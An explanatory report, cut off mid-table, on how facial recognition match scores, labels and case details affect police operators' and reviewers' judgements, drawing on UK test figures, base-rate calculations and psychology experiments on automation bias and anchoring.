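# How facial recognition match scores shape police officers' judgement and suspicion

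## What a match score is and who acts on it

Facial recognition software compares the image of an unknown face with stored images of known people and measures how alike they are. Police forces use it to look for wanted or missing people in a crowd, and to identify a face in a photograph or video. In England and Wales, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024, and police ran 252,798 searches on images they had obtained after an event. The software produces an alert or a list of faces, often with a number attached, and a person then has to decide what to do about it. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* reports that forces using live cameras maintain that a human always makes the final decision.

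How independent that decision is remains in dispute. Fussey, Davies and Innes, three sociologists who had studied British police trials of live facial recognition, pointed out in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (2021) that the technology changes where suspicion starts. An officer who receives an alert starts from a computer's suggestion about a man he had not yet noticed, rather than from his own memory of a wanted man's face. The technology, they wrote, "performs a framing and priming role in how suspicion is generated".

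The claim that match scores shape officers' judgement and suspicion has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is about who gets looked at, and it is true by design, because thousands of people walk past and the officer turns to the one whose face produced an alert. Fussey and colleagues connect this with what the criminologist David Matza called "bureaucratic suspicion", which starts from police records about people rather than evidence about a particular crime. A watchlist of custody photographs points officers towards people the police already know. The second part is about what happens once the officer looks. An alert might make two faces seem more alike, lead the officer to accept a weaker likeness, or affect how he interprets the person's behaviour. We can't tell from the system's design whether any of these effects occur. Fussey and colleagues don't hold that the algorithm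 decides, and they prefer "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition because officers choose the watchlist and the settings and reject some of the alerts.

"Framing" and "priming" are used here in a sociological sense, for information that officers knowingly receive, such as an alert on a screen with a photograph beside it. Psychologists also use "priming" for experiments in which a cue that people do not notice, or do not connect with the task, shifts their later behaviour. Other laboratories have failed to reproduce several well-known results from such experiments. The claim about policing does not depend on those results, because operators know that they have read an alert.

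### Live and retrospective use

In live use, cameras film people as they walk through a "zone of recognition", where the camera can get a usable picture of a face. Within seconds, the software compares each face with a watchlist, a set of images the force puts together for the deployment. If a face scores high enough against one of those images, the system raises an alert, which the operator sees first. In the trials, two operators usually sat in a van, compared the camera image with the watchlist photograph and decided whether the match was credible. If they thought it was, they sent street officers to find the person and check their identity.

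The routine has changed little since. The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes a deployment in Victoria, central London, with a watchlist of about 17,000 people. An alert reached an officer in the control van, and officers nearby stopped a man, questioned him briefly and let him go. Half an hour later, officers handcuffed a man after a second alert. The van is no longer essential. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that in a six-month pilot in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police used cameras on lampposts and other street furniture, which officers monitored from elsewhere.

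Retrospective use starts after a crime or other event is over. An investigator submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a security camera, as the probe image. The software searches a gallery of stored images and returns a candidate list, with the most similar face at the top. For British police, the gallery may be the Police National Database, an intelligence system that forces share. All its users receive training, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's search software. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), notes that more than one officer typically judges the candidates, for example a facial recognition officer and then the investigating officer. Some cases also go to a facial examiner, a specialist trained to compare faces feature by feature. These people can take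 their time, because they don't have to decide before someone walks away. But they may name a suspect whom nothing else yet connects with the crime.

Police also have an intermediate option, in which an officer photographs someone with a phone, searches a database on the spot and judges the result themselves. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) assumed a list of up to six faces for this use. The 2021 claim fits this use less well because the officer has singled the person out before searching.

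### From a face to a number

The software first locates the face in the image. A neural network then converts it into a vector, a string of numbers (typically several hundred) that one can picture as an arrow pointing in some direction. Engineers train the network so that two photographs of one person give arrows pointing nearly the same way, while photographs of different people give arrows that diverge. As Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, explain, the similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

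cosine = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results; the bottom multiplies their lengths. For example, with the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has a length of 5, so the bottom is 25 and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The calculation doesn't involve probability, and it gives 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

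The number on the reviewer's screen may differ from the cosine. Mueller and colleagues used a research system whose scores on their set of faces could run from −0.1 to 1, with anything above 0.3 counting as a match. They thought participants would find a cut-off of 0.5 easier to understand, so they rescaled the scores. Raw scores from 0.3 to 1 became 0.5 to 1, and raw scores from −0.1 to 0.3 became 0 to 0.5. A raw 0.4 therefore appeared as about 0.57, and a raw 0.2 as about 0.38. A raw difference of 0.1 changed the displayed number by 0.125 below the cut-off but by only about 0.07 above it.

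Commercial products have their own scales. The default threshold in NeoFace, the NEC product that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police have used, is 0.6. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used 55 as its main setting for a rival live system, because some deployments had used it. The best settings for the Idemia algorithm were between 3052 and 3981. The National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable.

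The system threshold is the score at which the system treats a resemblance as a possible match, and people set it. During the trials, the Metropolitan Police kept to the supplier's recommendation of 0.55, while South Wales Police moved from 0.55 to 0.59 to improve its results. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but also misses some of the people the police are looking for. Fussey and colleagues observe that a higher threshold also means the algorithm does more of the sorting before an operator sees anything.

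### Why 0.6 does not mean 60 per cent

The meaning of a match score depends on the software's scale, so there is no basis for reading 0.6 as "sixty per cent sure" or 98 as close to certainty. On the Idemia scale, a 98 would indicate almost no resemblance, since even with the threshold at 2010 the software returned a stranger in about 5 per cent of searches for people not in the gallery. On the Corsight scale, where the threshold was 55, the laboratory saw no false alert above 61, so a 62 was strong evidence.

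Even within one product, a given score does not correspond to a fixed chance that the match is correct. The most detailed British figures come from *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023), which tested NeoFace for the National Physical Laboratory. Mansfield ran about 4,000 searches with photographs of about 400 volunteers against roughly 178,000 custody images. Identical twins aside, the highest score between two different people was 0.653. Thirteen searches gave the right person a lower score than that, typically because glasses reflected the light or the eyes were in shadow. So a score of 0.63 could belong to a stranger who looks similar, or to the person sought, photographed in difficult lighting. The identical twins among the volunteers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, which is the usual range for two photographs of the same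 person.

On much the same photographs, the Idemia algorithm separated the two groups with no overlap. At any threshold from 3052 to 3981, it found every person who was in the gallery and returned nobody for those who were not. But these were good photographs, mostly in focus and with the whole face visible. Probe images in real investigations vary far more, and the laboratory notes that the range of scores can shift with image quality, so a force may have to adjust its threshold again.

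The meaning of a score also depends on whose face it is. In the test of the Police National Database's software, made by Cognitec, the laboratory set the threshold at 0.8 and searched for volunteers who were not in the gallery. The software wrongly returned a candidate in 0.04 per cent of searches for white volunteers and 9.9 per cent of searches for black women. A score just above 0.8 is therefore much weaker evidence of a match when the search is for a black woman than when it is for a white person.

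### Lists that are never empty

A system with a threshold returns no faces if none scores high enough. Many retrospective searches have no threshold, so the software sorts the gallery by score and returns the first 10, 50 or 200 faces. In its tests, the US standards institute, NIST, calls a search with a threshold of zero "investigation" and one with a threshold above zero "identification" (*Face Recognition Vendor Test*, 2021).

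The search works very well when the person is in the gallery, at least with good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory ran 3,513 such searches on the Cognitec software against about 180,000 images. The right person came first in 3,510 searches and second in two, and the software could not process the picture in the remaining one. When the person is absent, the search still returns a list of the same length, but it contains only other people, ranked by similarity even if none is very similar. The reviewer sees a ranked list in both situations, and the order itself may sway the choice.

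Adding a threshold would empty many of the misleading lists, but it would also remove some correct matches. With the Cognitec software set at 0.70, 32.6 per cent of searches for people who were not in the database still produced at least one candidate. This fell to 2.7 per cent at 0.80 and to zero at 0.90, but at 0.90 the software also missed the right person in about 8 per cent of searches for people who were in the database. An investigator with one blurred image and no other lead may well prefer a long list that might include the culprit. That choice is defensible as long as everyone who later handles the list knows that the software would have returned just as many candidates if the police had never photographed the culprit.

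A larger gallery also makes false matches more likely in both live and retrospective searches, because each additional image is another chance for a stranger to resemble the person in the probe image. Mansfield gives a false alert rate of about 1 in 6,000 passers-by for a watchlist of 10,000 images, and about 1 in 60,000 for a watchlist of 1,000. Both figures correspond to roughly one false match in 60 million comparisons between two faces. Errors this rare still occur regularly because the system makes so many comparisons.

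### How many alerts are right

Suppose that 10,000 people pass a camera and 2 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90 per cent of listed people, so it raises 1.8 correct alerts on average. It also raises one false alert for every 6,000 people who are not listed, which adds about 1.7 false alerts, so about 52 per cent of all alerts are correct. If it instead raises one false alert for every 1,000 unlisted people, there are about 10 false alerts, and only about 15 per cent of all alerts are correct.

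Using odds makes it easier to repeat the calculation for other crowds. Before any alert, the odds that a given passer-by is on the list are 2 to 9,998, or about 1 to 5,000. An alert is 5,400 times as likely for a listed person as for anyone else (0.9 divided by 1/6,000). Multiplying the two gives slightly better than even odds that an alert is correct. If the crowd contained 10 listed people instead of 2, the odds would rise to more than 5 to 1, and 84 per cent of alerts would be correct. The software and the threshold would be the same, and the score on the operator's screen might be too, because it does not reflect how many listed people are in the crowd.

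Both false alert rates in the example are close to measured ones. Mansfield found that NeoFace, at a threshold of 0.6 and with a watchlist of 10,000, detected 89 per cent of listed people and raised a false alert for about 1 person in 6,000. For earlier versions of the software, he cites a detection rate of 72 per cent and a false alert rate of 1 in 1,000, with watchlists of only 2,000 to 4,000. The newest official test of a live system, the March 2026 test of Corsight's software, used the same volunteers. Researchers had sent them repeatedly past the cameras at five real deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. The first three columns below give the National Physical Laboratory's figures, with false alert rates for a watchlist of 18,000. The last column applies those figures to the crowd of 10,000 with 2 listed people.

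| System threshold | Listed people detected | False alerts among other passers-by | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | about 13% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | about 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | about 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | about 78% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 makes the system miss seven more of every hundred listed people, but it also makes most alerts correct, up from a minority at 45. However, the false alert rates at the highest thresholds are based on little data. The laboratory observed only seven false alerts at 55 and two at 60, both from one volunteer, using a watchlist of 180,000, and then scaled the rates down. The detection rates are probably too high, because the volunteers' watchlist photographs were taken on the same day as the video, while a custody photograph may be years old.

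Police usually report the false alert rate, but a system can look very different under another measure. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales, defines the rate as a proportion of everyone who passes through the zone of recognition. Nearly all of them are not on the watchlist and never produce an alert, so the rate is almost always tiny. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) describes another crowd of 10,000, in which a system produces 10 matches and 7 are wrong. The false positive rate is 0.07 per cent, but the precision, which is the share of matches that are correct, is 30 per cent. An operator judging an alert needs the precision. The College's guidance suggests that false alerts should stay below 1 in 1,000 in most deployments, and in the example above a system at that limit would be wrong in about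 85 of every 100 alerts.

The figures that police now report from the street are far better than any of this would lead one to expect. In 2024–25, according to POST, the Metropolitan Police's cameras raised 2,077 alerts at a threshold of 0.6, and 2,067 of them were true, or 99.5 per cent. The force's director Lindsey Chiswick, whom The Straits Times quotes, put the false alerts at 10 among more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025. In the Croydon pilot the force counted one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by. (A Home Office trial at the port of Holyhead in November 2025, which Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* covers, had no false alerts at a threshold of 0.64, but with about 7,500 faces and smaller watchlists one would expect at most one or so anyway.)

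At Mansfield's rate of 1 in 6,000, 3 million faces would have produced about 500 false alerts, not 10. Precision was high partly because true alerts were more common in these crowds. About 7 in every 10,000 people the Metropolitan Police scanned produced one, against fewer than 2 in the worked example, and this difference alone would raise the share of correct alerts to around 80 per cent. The rest must come from a lower rate of false alerts, for reasons that are unclear. Mansfield deliberately recruited a mixed group of volunteers, and a handful of them accounted for all the false alerts, so his rate may not apply to an ordinary London crowd. The way false alerts are counted could also contribute. Under the College of Policing's *Terminology*, an operator can judge an alert false from the images, without anyone approaching the person. It becomes a "confirmed" false alert only when officers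 have stopped the person and found that it was someone else. As Radiya-Dixit notes, if the operator accepts a match and nobody speaks to the person, it is uncertain whether the match was correct.

The gap between 52 per cent and 99.5 per cent affects whether officers should trust an alert. If half of all alerts are wrong, an officer who believes each one will stop many innocent people. But if only one in two hundred is wrong, that trust is nearly always justified, and an operator who rejects alerts on his own judgement will mostly let wanted people go. It is therefore not a fault in itself for an alert to change an officer's mind. Fussey and colleagues also observed an earlier generation of the software than the one now used on London's streets, at thresholds between 0.55 and 0.59.

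### The person who checks

The case for a human check assumes that people can tell when the software is wrong. People are very good at matching familiar faces. But according to Mueller and colleagues' summary of the research, their average accuracy at deciding whether two photographs show the same stranger is often only 70 to 80 per cent, and lower on hard tests. Experience alone does not seem to help much. In several studies, passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better than untrained people, although one German study found an advantage for passport officers. Facial examiners and "super-recognisers", people with an unusual natural gift for faces, do reliably better, but the operator in the van may be neither.

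Two further findings apply especially to checking an accurate system. Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger showed that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Participants overlooked 25 per cent of mismatches when half the pairs showed different people, and nearly 50 per cent when one pair in ten did. Wrong alerts from a good live system are much rarer than one in ten. Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock found that human accuracy on a pair of faces correlates with the algorithm's score for it, so people and software tend to make mistakes on the same pairs. Reviewers are therefore least accurate on the pairs that the check is meant to catch. This is to be expected with a false alert, because the software has searched thousands of strangers and returned the one who looks most like the passer-by.

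Researchers distinguish several ways in which the system's output, or what comes with it, can distort a judgement. Anchoring occurs when a number seen first pulls a later estimate towards it. A reviewer who has read "0.9" may rate two faces as more alike than he would have after reading "0.5", even if he means to ignore the number. Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than it deserves against other evidence. An operator would show it if he noticed that the two faces had eyes of different colours but sent officers after the person anyway because the system had raised an alert. Relying heavily on a system is not always automation bias, since following one that is right 99.5 times in 100 may be the best thing an operator can do. The opposite error is relying too little on a reliable aid, for which Mueller and colleagues use the established term "disuse".

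Contextual bias, by contrast, occurs when case information that has no bearing on the faces, such as a criminal record, affects how someone compares them. In the South Wales trials, the alert included a colour for the watchlisted person's category, and red meant a risk of danger. An officer about to approach somebody has good reason to want to know that, but the colour is not evidence of whether the man on the camera is the man in the photograph. The operator who has to decide that question sees the colour along with the two faces. Because an alert can show the verdict, the score and the case information at once, researchers need experiments that change one and hold the others constant to tell which of them influenced the operator, since an observer in the van cannot.

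## How a "match" label changes the decision

The simplest output a facial recognition system can give is a label, "same person" or "different people", with no number or case information. Researchers can isolate the label's effect by showing half the participants a pair of faces with one label and the other half the same pair with the opposite label.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who answers "same" more often after a "same" label may have become worse at comparing faces, or just more willing to say "same". The percentage of correct answers does not distinguish between these possibilities, but signal detection theory does. It assumes that each pair of faces gives the reviewer an impression of likeness, which varies in strength. Pairs showing the same person tend to give stronger impressions than pairs showing two people, but the two groups overlap because some strangers look alike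 and some photographs of the same person do not. The reviewer answers "same" whenever the impression is stronger than a cut-off, called the criterion.

Two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. H is the proportion of same-person pairs to which the observer correctly answers "same", and F is the proportion of different-person pairs to which he wrongly answers "same". If the impressions in both groups follow bell-shaped curves of equal width, then:

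d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.77) is about 0.75 and z(0.23) is about −0.75. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and it is zero for someone who cannot tell the pairs apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the centres. A positive c means the observer requires more likeness before saying "same", and a negative c means the observer requires less.

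An observer with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0 accepts 77 per cent of same-person pairs and 23 per cent of different-person pairs. If his criterion moves to −0.5, he accepts 89 per cent of same-person pairs, but also 40 per cent of different-person pairs. His ability to tell faces apart has not changed. If half the pairs show one person, his overall accuracy falls only from 77 to 75 per cent, so a researcher who measured only accuracy could easily miss the three-quarters rise in false matches.

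How far the criterion should move depends on how often the label is right. If a "same" label is right three times in four, the odds in its favour are 3 to 1. The criterion that gives the most correct answers is then −ln(odds)/d′. For our observer, this is −1.1/1.5, or about −0.73. The formula assumes that the label's errors are independent of the observer's. People and software tend to confuse the same faces, so in practice the best shift is smaller.

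### Following a label despite instructions

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports three experiments modelled on airport passport gates, where a human operator is supposed to overrule the software's mistakes. In each experiment, 30 students compared 210 pairs of photographs. A coloured label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent were wrong and 20 per cent were unresolved.

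The researchers told the first group to ignore the labels because, although most were correct, some were not. The labels still affected their answers. On same-person pairs, accuracy was 81 per cent with a correct label, 76 per cent with an unresolved one and 72 per cent with a wrong one. On different-person pairs, the figures were 69, 63 and 61 per cent. The difference between correct and wrong labels was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from "unresolved".

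The researchers told the second group to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong, but did not tell them to ignore the labels. The gap roughly doubled. Accuracy fell from 85 to 66 per cent on same-person pairs and from 70 to 48 per cent on different-person pairs, so these students accepted about half of the different-person pairs labelled "same".

For the third group, Fysh and Bindemann removed all wrong labels from the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they also told participants after each answer whether it was correct. When wrong labels then appeared, they lowered accuracy by 25 points on same-person pairs and 39 points on different-person pairs. Of the three experiments, this one is most like working with a good live system, whose operator sees a long run of correct alerts before a false one. But the 39-point figure comes from only 30 answers, because the last block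 gave each participant just one different-person pair with a wrong label.

The labels also differed in reliability. Because 195 of the 210 pairs showed the same person, a "same" label in the first two experiments was right 39 times out of 40, while a "different" label was wrong 13 times out of 16. Students who doubted "different" labels were therefore being sensible, whether or not they knew how often those labels were wrong.

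Fysh and Bindemann suggested that participants in the third experiment may have attended to the labels instead of the faces. If so, their sensitivity should have been lower, because people who look less carefully at two faces have less information for judging whether they match.

### Whether sensitivity falls

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested whether such labels change people's decisions, using 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. The volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, without a time limit. Two further pairs showed celebrities, and the researchers excluded 33 people who got these wrong. A control group saw no labels. The other volunteers read that a computer, or a human, had already reviewed each pair, and saw the verdict printed with the faces. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and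 "different people" for the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale, from −3 ("absolutely certain these are different people") through 0 ("not sure") to 3 ("absolutely certain this is the same person"). In the main analysis, answers of 1 or more counted as "same".

Volunteers' decision criterion shifted with the label: it was 0.27 after a "different" label, 0.05 after a "same" label and 0.16 in the control group. Volunteers judged 25 per cent of different-person pairs to be the same person after a "same" label, compared with 17 per cent after a "different" label. For same-person pairs, the figures were 72 and 66 per cent. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 73 per cent after a "same" label and 75 per cent after a "different" label.

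Labels did not clearly change sensitivity, which was 1.39 without labels, 1.38 after "different" and 1.24 after "same", with overlapping margins of error. Howard and colleagues concluded that labels do not work by drawing attention away from the faces. Their data are evidence against a large loss of sensitivity but are consistent with a small one, since the plausible range after a "same" label was 1.09 to 1.38. Their volunteers also had unlimited time and no experience of the labels being right. Fysh and Bindemann's third group, by contrast, had just worked through 140 pairs without a wrong label, which may well make people look less carefully.

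In Howard and colleagues' study, labels moved the average rating by 0.39 of a step along the scale, and the change was statistically significant for 6 of the 12 pairs. They write in their abstract that labels shifted judgements by a full step, but that applies only around the middle of the scale, where a label could turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". That part of the scale matters most for an operator deciding whether to send officers after someone.

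A reviewer's agreement is also slightly weaker evidence of a true match if he has seen the label. Without a label, volunteers answered "same" to 70 per cent of same-person pairs and 19 per cent of different-person pairs, so a "same" answer was 3.7 times as likely for a true match as for a false one. After a "same" label, the figures were 72 and 25 per cent, a ratio of 2.9. Suppose half of a system's alerts are correct and an operator with these error rates accepts one. The chance that the alert is correct rises from 50 to 79 per cent if he judged the faces without knowing the label, but only to 74 per cent if he knew it.

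### A computer's verdict or a colleague's

The label had about the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person. Changing the label from "different" to "same" raised false matches by 8.7 percentage points in the computer group and 8.3 points in the human group. Correct matches rose by 5.8 and 5.2 points, respectively.

Before the task, Howard and colleagues asked each group whether it trusted its source to identify a person. In the computer group, 8 per cent said no, compared with 18 per cent in the human group, so one might have expected the computer to have a larger effect. But similar proportions said yes, 56 per cent in the computer group and 53 per cent in the human group, so it would be an exaggeration to say that volunteers generally trusted computers and distrusted people. In the control group, 73 per cent trusted themselves.

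This experiment found no evidence that people defer to a machine's verdict because it comes from a machine. A second human reviewer who knows the first reviewer's decision may be just as swayed by it as by a machine's. This matters for retrospective searches, which often involve two reviewers.

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 195 people watched short videos, made to look like security footage, of someone walking down a corridor. They then had to recognise the person from memory. Before some of the test faces, participants read a verdict, supposedly from a super-recogniser, that the face did or did not match the person in the video. When a face did match, being told so made participants faster, more confident and more accurate. Those who scored higher on a test of face memory were no less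 susceptible to the verdicts. But only one participant scored in the super-recogniser range, so the result is weak evidence about whether super-recognisers are susceptible.

### When the faces give less to go on

If people use a label to make up for weak evidence, the label should have more influence when the faces are harder to compare. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the Maryland task on tablets with 150 people. Some saw the original pairs, while others saw a digital mask over the lower part of one face. The labels were again random.

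Without masks, the criterion moved by 0.21 between the two labels, almost exactly as before. With only about 50 people in the group, this shift was not statistically significant on its own. With masks, the criterion moved by 0.45. Most of the harm came from false matches, which rose from 13 per cent after a "different" label to 33 per cent after a "same" label.

Barragan and colleagues then ran a second study with 497 people. They told one group that the algorithm was right 65 per cent of the time and another that it was right 95 per cent of the time. Both figures were made up, and the labels were still right half the time. The columns below give each rate after a "different" label, then after a "same" label.

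| Study and condition | Correct matches | False matches | Shift in criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | 66% → 72% | 17% → 25% | 0.22 |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 75% → 82% | 16% → 21% | 0.21 |
| Barragan and colleagues, masks | 52% → 59% | 13% → 33% | 0.45 |
| Masks, "65% accurate" | 59% → 66% | 24% → 29% | 0.16 |
| Masks, "95% accurate" | 61% → 67% | 21% → 32% | 0.25 |

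Giving people an accuracy figure seems to have reduced the influence of the labels, even when the figure was 95 per cent. Barragan and colleagues suggest that people who are told nothing about errors assume the software is highly accurate. That is plausible, but the masked groups with and without an accuracy figure came from separate studies, and the group without one had only 50 people. The difference from that group was statistically significant for people told 65 per cent, but Barragan and colleagues report no such result for those told 95 per cent.

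The label had a larger effect when faces were masked, which could be rational. The formula for the best criterion divides the log odds that the label is right by d′, so someone whose trust in the software stays the same should shift their criterion more when the faces are harder to tell apart. Masks reduced d′ from about 1.7 to about 0.9. By that formula, the shift should have grown by a factor of about 1.8, and it grew by a factor of 2.1.

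The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much weight people put on the labels. In the first study, with or without masks, they behaved on average as if a label was right about 55 per cent of the time. For those who had read "95 per cent", the figure was about 53 per cent. That is slightly too much weight for random labels, but would be far too little for a system that really was right 95 times in 100. These averages could come from a few people who followed every label or from many who were slightly influenced by them.

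The results with masked faces also weaken the claim that labels don't affect sensitivity. When faces were masked and no accuracy figure was given, sensitivity (d′) was 1.19 after a "different" label and 0.67 after a "same" label. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but it is much larger than in the earlier experiment.

Police reviewers see many partly hidden or blurred faces, so the masked result is probably more relevant to them. The pairs were still easier than a real false match, because none would have fooled a modern commercial algorithm, as Barragan and colleagues note.

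### Do the faces look more alike?

A change in criterion sounds like a change in how people choose their answers rather than in what they see. Howard and colleagues write in their introduction that the label "shifts the human's perception of face similarity", but in their conclusion they place the effect at "higher levels of decision making". Their measurements cannot show which description is right.

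In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (2015), Witt, Taylor and colleagues explained the problem with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. They simulated observers who judged whether a line was "short" (5 cm) or "long" (7 cm), using a cut-off of 6 cm. Outward tails made both lines look longer, so the observers answered "long" more often. This changed c but not d′, even though the observers' cut-off stayed the same. The results were much the same when they simulated observers who saw the lines correctly but moved their cut-off.

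This happens because c measures the position of the cut-off relative to the two curves. Moving both curves up changes c by as much as moving the cut-off down by the same distance. A "same" label might therefore make every pair of faces look slightly more alike, or it might only reduce the likeness that the reviewer requires. Either would produce the figures that Howard and colleagues found.

Response times and confidence ratings also do not easily show whether a label changes perception or decision-making. Some psychologists fit a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries. They treat a bias in the speed of the build-up as a sign of altered perception, and a change in its starting point as a sign of altered decision-making. Others find the stimulus at which people are slowest or least confident, and treat a shift in that point as perceptual. Chen and Rahnev,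 in *Signatures proposed to index perceptual effects emerge in a purely cognitive task*, tried both methods on a task in which perception could not be at issue. Participants saw a cue that made one of two overlapping ranges more likely or better rewarded, then judged which range a number, such as 138, came from. The supposed signs of altered perception still appeared, although the response-time version was less consistent.

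A better test is to show the verdict after the faces have gone, when it cannot change how they looked. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used this order for a different purpose. Their 129 participants saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and answered once it had disappeared. They then saw the verdict of a simulated system, which was right for 92.3 per cent of pairs, and answered again. Their accuracy improved overall but fell on the pairs the system got wrong. So a verdict can change people's answers without changing what they see, though it may have changed how they remembered the faces.

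That does not rule out an additional effect when the label is on screen while the reviewer examines the faces. To measure it, researchers would have to compare labels shown before the faces with labels shown after them. Chen and Rahnev describe a similar earlier experiment, in which Ji Won Bang and Rahnev gave people cues about the likely stimulus either before or after it appeared. Both timings had equivalent effects on how people used what they saw, which suggests that the cues altered decisions and not perception. Howard's and Barragan's teams showed the labels and faces together, so their data do not allow this comparison.

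How a "match" label influences an officer affects what he can honestly say about the match. If the label makes two faces look more alike, an officer who reports a strong likeness is describing what he saw, and he can't tell how much of that likeness came from the label. He may sincerely present the software's result as his own recognition of the face. If the label only makes him readier to say "same", he could at least in principle report that he was unsure from the faces alone and that the label decided his answer.

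Some indirect evidence suggests that people do not notice the label's influence. In Barragan and colleagues' first study, participants were less accurate and relied more on the labels when they judged masked faces, yet their average confidence was identical to that for unmasked faces. The researchers infer that the influence grew "apparently without reviewer awareness". However, someone who knowingly relies on a label may feel confident for that very reason, so the confidence ratings do not show what participants thought they were relying on. Fysh and Bindemann's first group followed labels they had been told to ignore, but this does not show that the effect was involuntary, because those students knew that most of the labels were correct and so had a good reason to use them.

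## How a displayed score changes perceived similarity

A label gives a reviewer only a verdict, whereas a score also shows how similar the software rated a face to the probe image. If a reviewer sees "98" beside one face and "84" beside another, the numbers may anchor his own ratings of the likeness. Psychologists disagree about why anchoring occurs, and their explanations lead to different predictions about whom the reviewer will pick.

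### Why a number pulls a judgement

In a typical anchoring experiment, people first say whether a quantity, such as Germany's annual mean temperature, is above or below a given number, such as 20°C. They then estimate the quantity, and those who started with a higher number tend to make higher estimates. According to *Anchoring in Numeric Judgments of Visual Stimuli*, this happens even when researchers tell people to disregard the number.

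One explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start from the number, move away from it, and stop at the first value that seems plausible, which is usually too soon. A reviewer who sees "98" would start from the idea that the two faces are almost identical, then lower his estimate only as far as a different hairline and a broader jaw forced him to. Because adjustment takes effort, the number should influence tired or hurried people more. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* cites an experiment in which people whose mental resources were depleted did adjust less. Teovanović (2019), in *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, also defends this account, although susceptibility to anchoring was only weakly related to intelligence or personality in the sample as a whole. However, several studies have found no sign of adjustment in the standard experiment, where the researcher supplies the number.

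*Anchoring Revisited* describes selective accessibility as the currently accepted explanation of anchoring. People consider whether the number could be right and mostly recall information that fits it. Someone considering whether 20°C is right for Germany might think of its hot summers. A reviewer who sees "98" would look for features that match, such as the shape of the ears, and pay less attention to those that don't. If this explanation is right, the reviewer should be able to name more similarities than differences, and his impression should last after the score is removed. He should also be more likely to pick that face, because the one-sided evidence affects his choice as much as his rating.

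The effect is shallower in two other accounts. Under numeric priming, a large number brings other large numbers to mind, so "98" would raise a rating even if it were the case number. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* describes another possibility, in which the number changes how people use the rating scale but not their impression of what they are rating. Ratings would then change, but choices would not. It is less obvious, though, how a number out of 100 would change what someone means by "4 out of 7".

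People may also assume that anyone who gives them a number has a reason for doing so. That assumption is wrong in most anchoring experiments, but a match score is meant to measure the similarity that the reviewer has to judge. A reviewer who gives a higher rating to the face marked 98 may therefore just be using the score as evidence. To demonstrate anchoring in the strict sense, a researcher would need to show that the score influences reviewers more than its accuracy justifies, or that it still influences them when they know it is irrelevant.

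### Random scores for three innocent men

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how people respond to scores that carry no information. They analysed the answers of 149 American adults, recruited online, after excluding seven who had guessed the purpose of the study. The two probe images were surveillance pictures from real criminal cases. For each, they used reverse image searches to find three similar-looking and presumably innocent people.

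In one task, the crime was an armed robbery and all the faces were of white men. Each candidate appeared beside the probe image in what looked like a screenshot from a facial recognition program, with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84 out of 100. Participants read that a higher score meant the algorithm had rated the face as more similar. But the researchers paired the faces and scores at random for each participant. Participants had unlimited time to rate each candidate's similarity to the probe from 1 to 7. They then picked the man they believed had committed the crime, or "none of them".

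The other task used black men and a different robbery, with biographical details instead of scores. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes and had recently been paroled, another had been in prison during the robbery, and the third had served in the US Coast Guard. The researchers again assigned these details at random. The percentages below are shares of the people who picked someone, 110 in the first task and 84 in the second.

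| Information beside the face | Mean similarity rating (1–7) | Share of choices |
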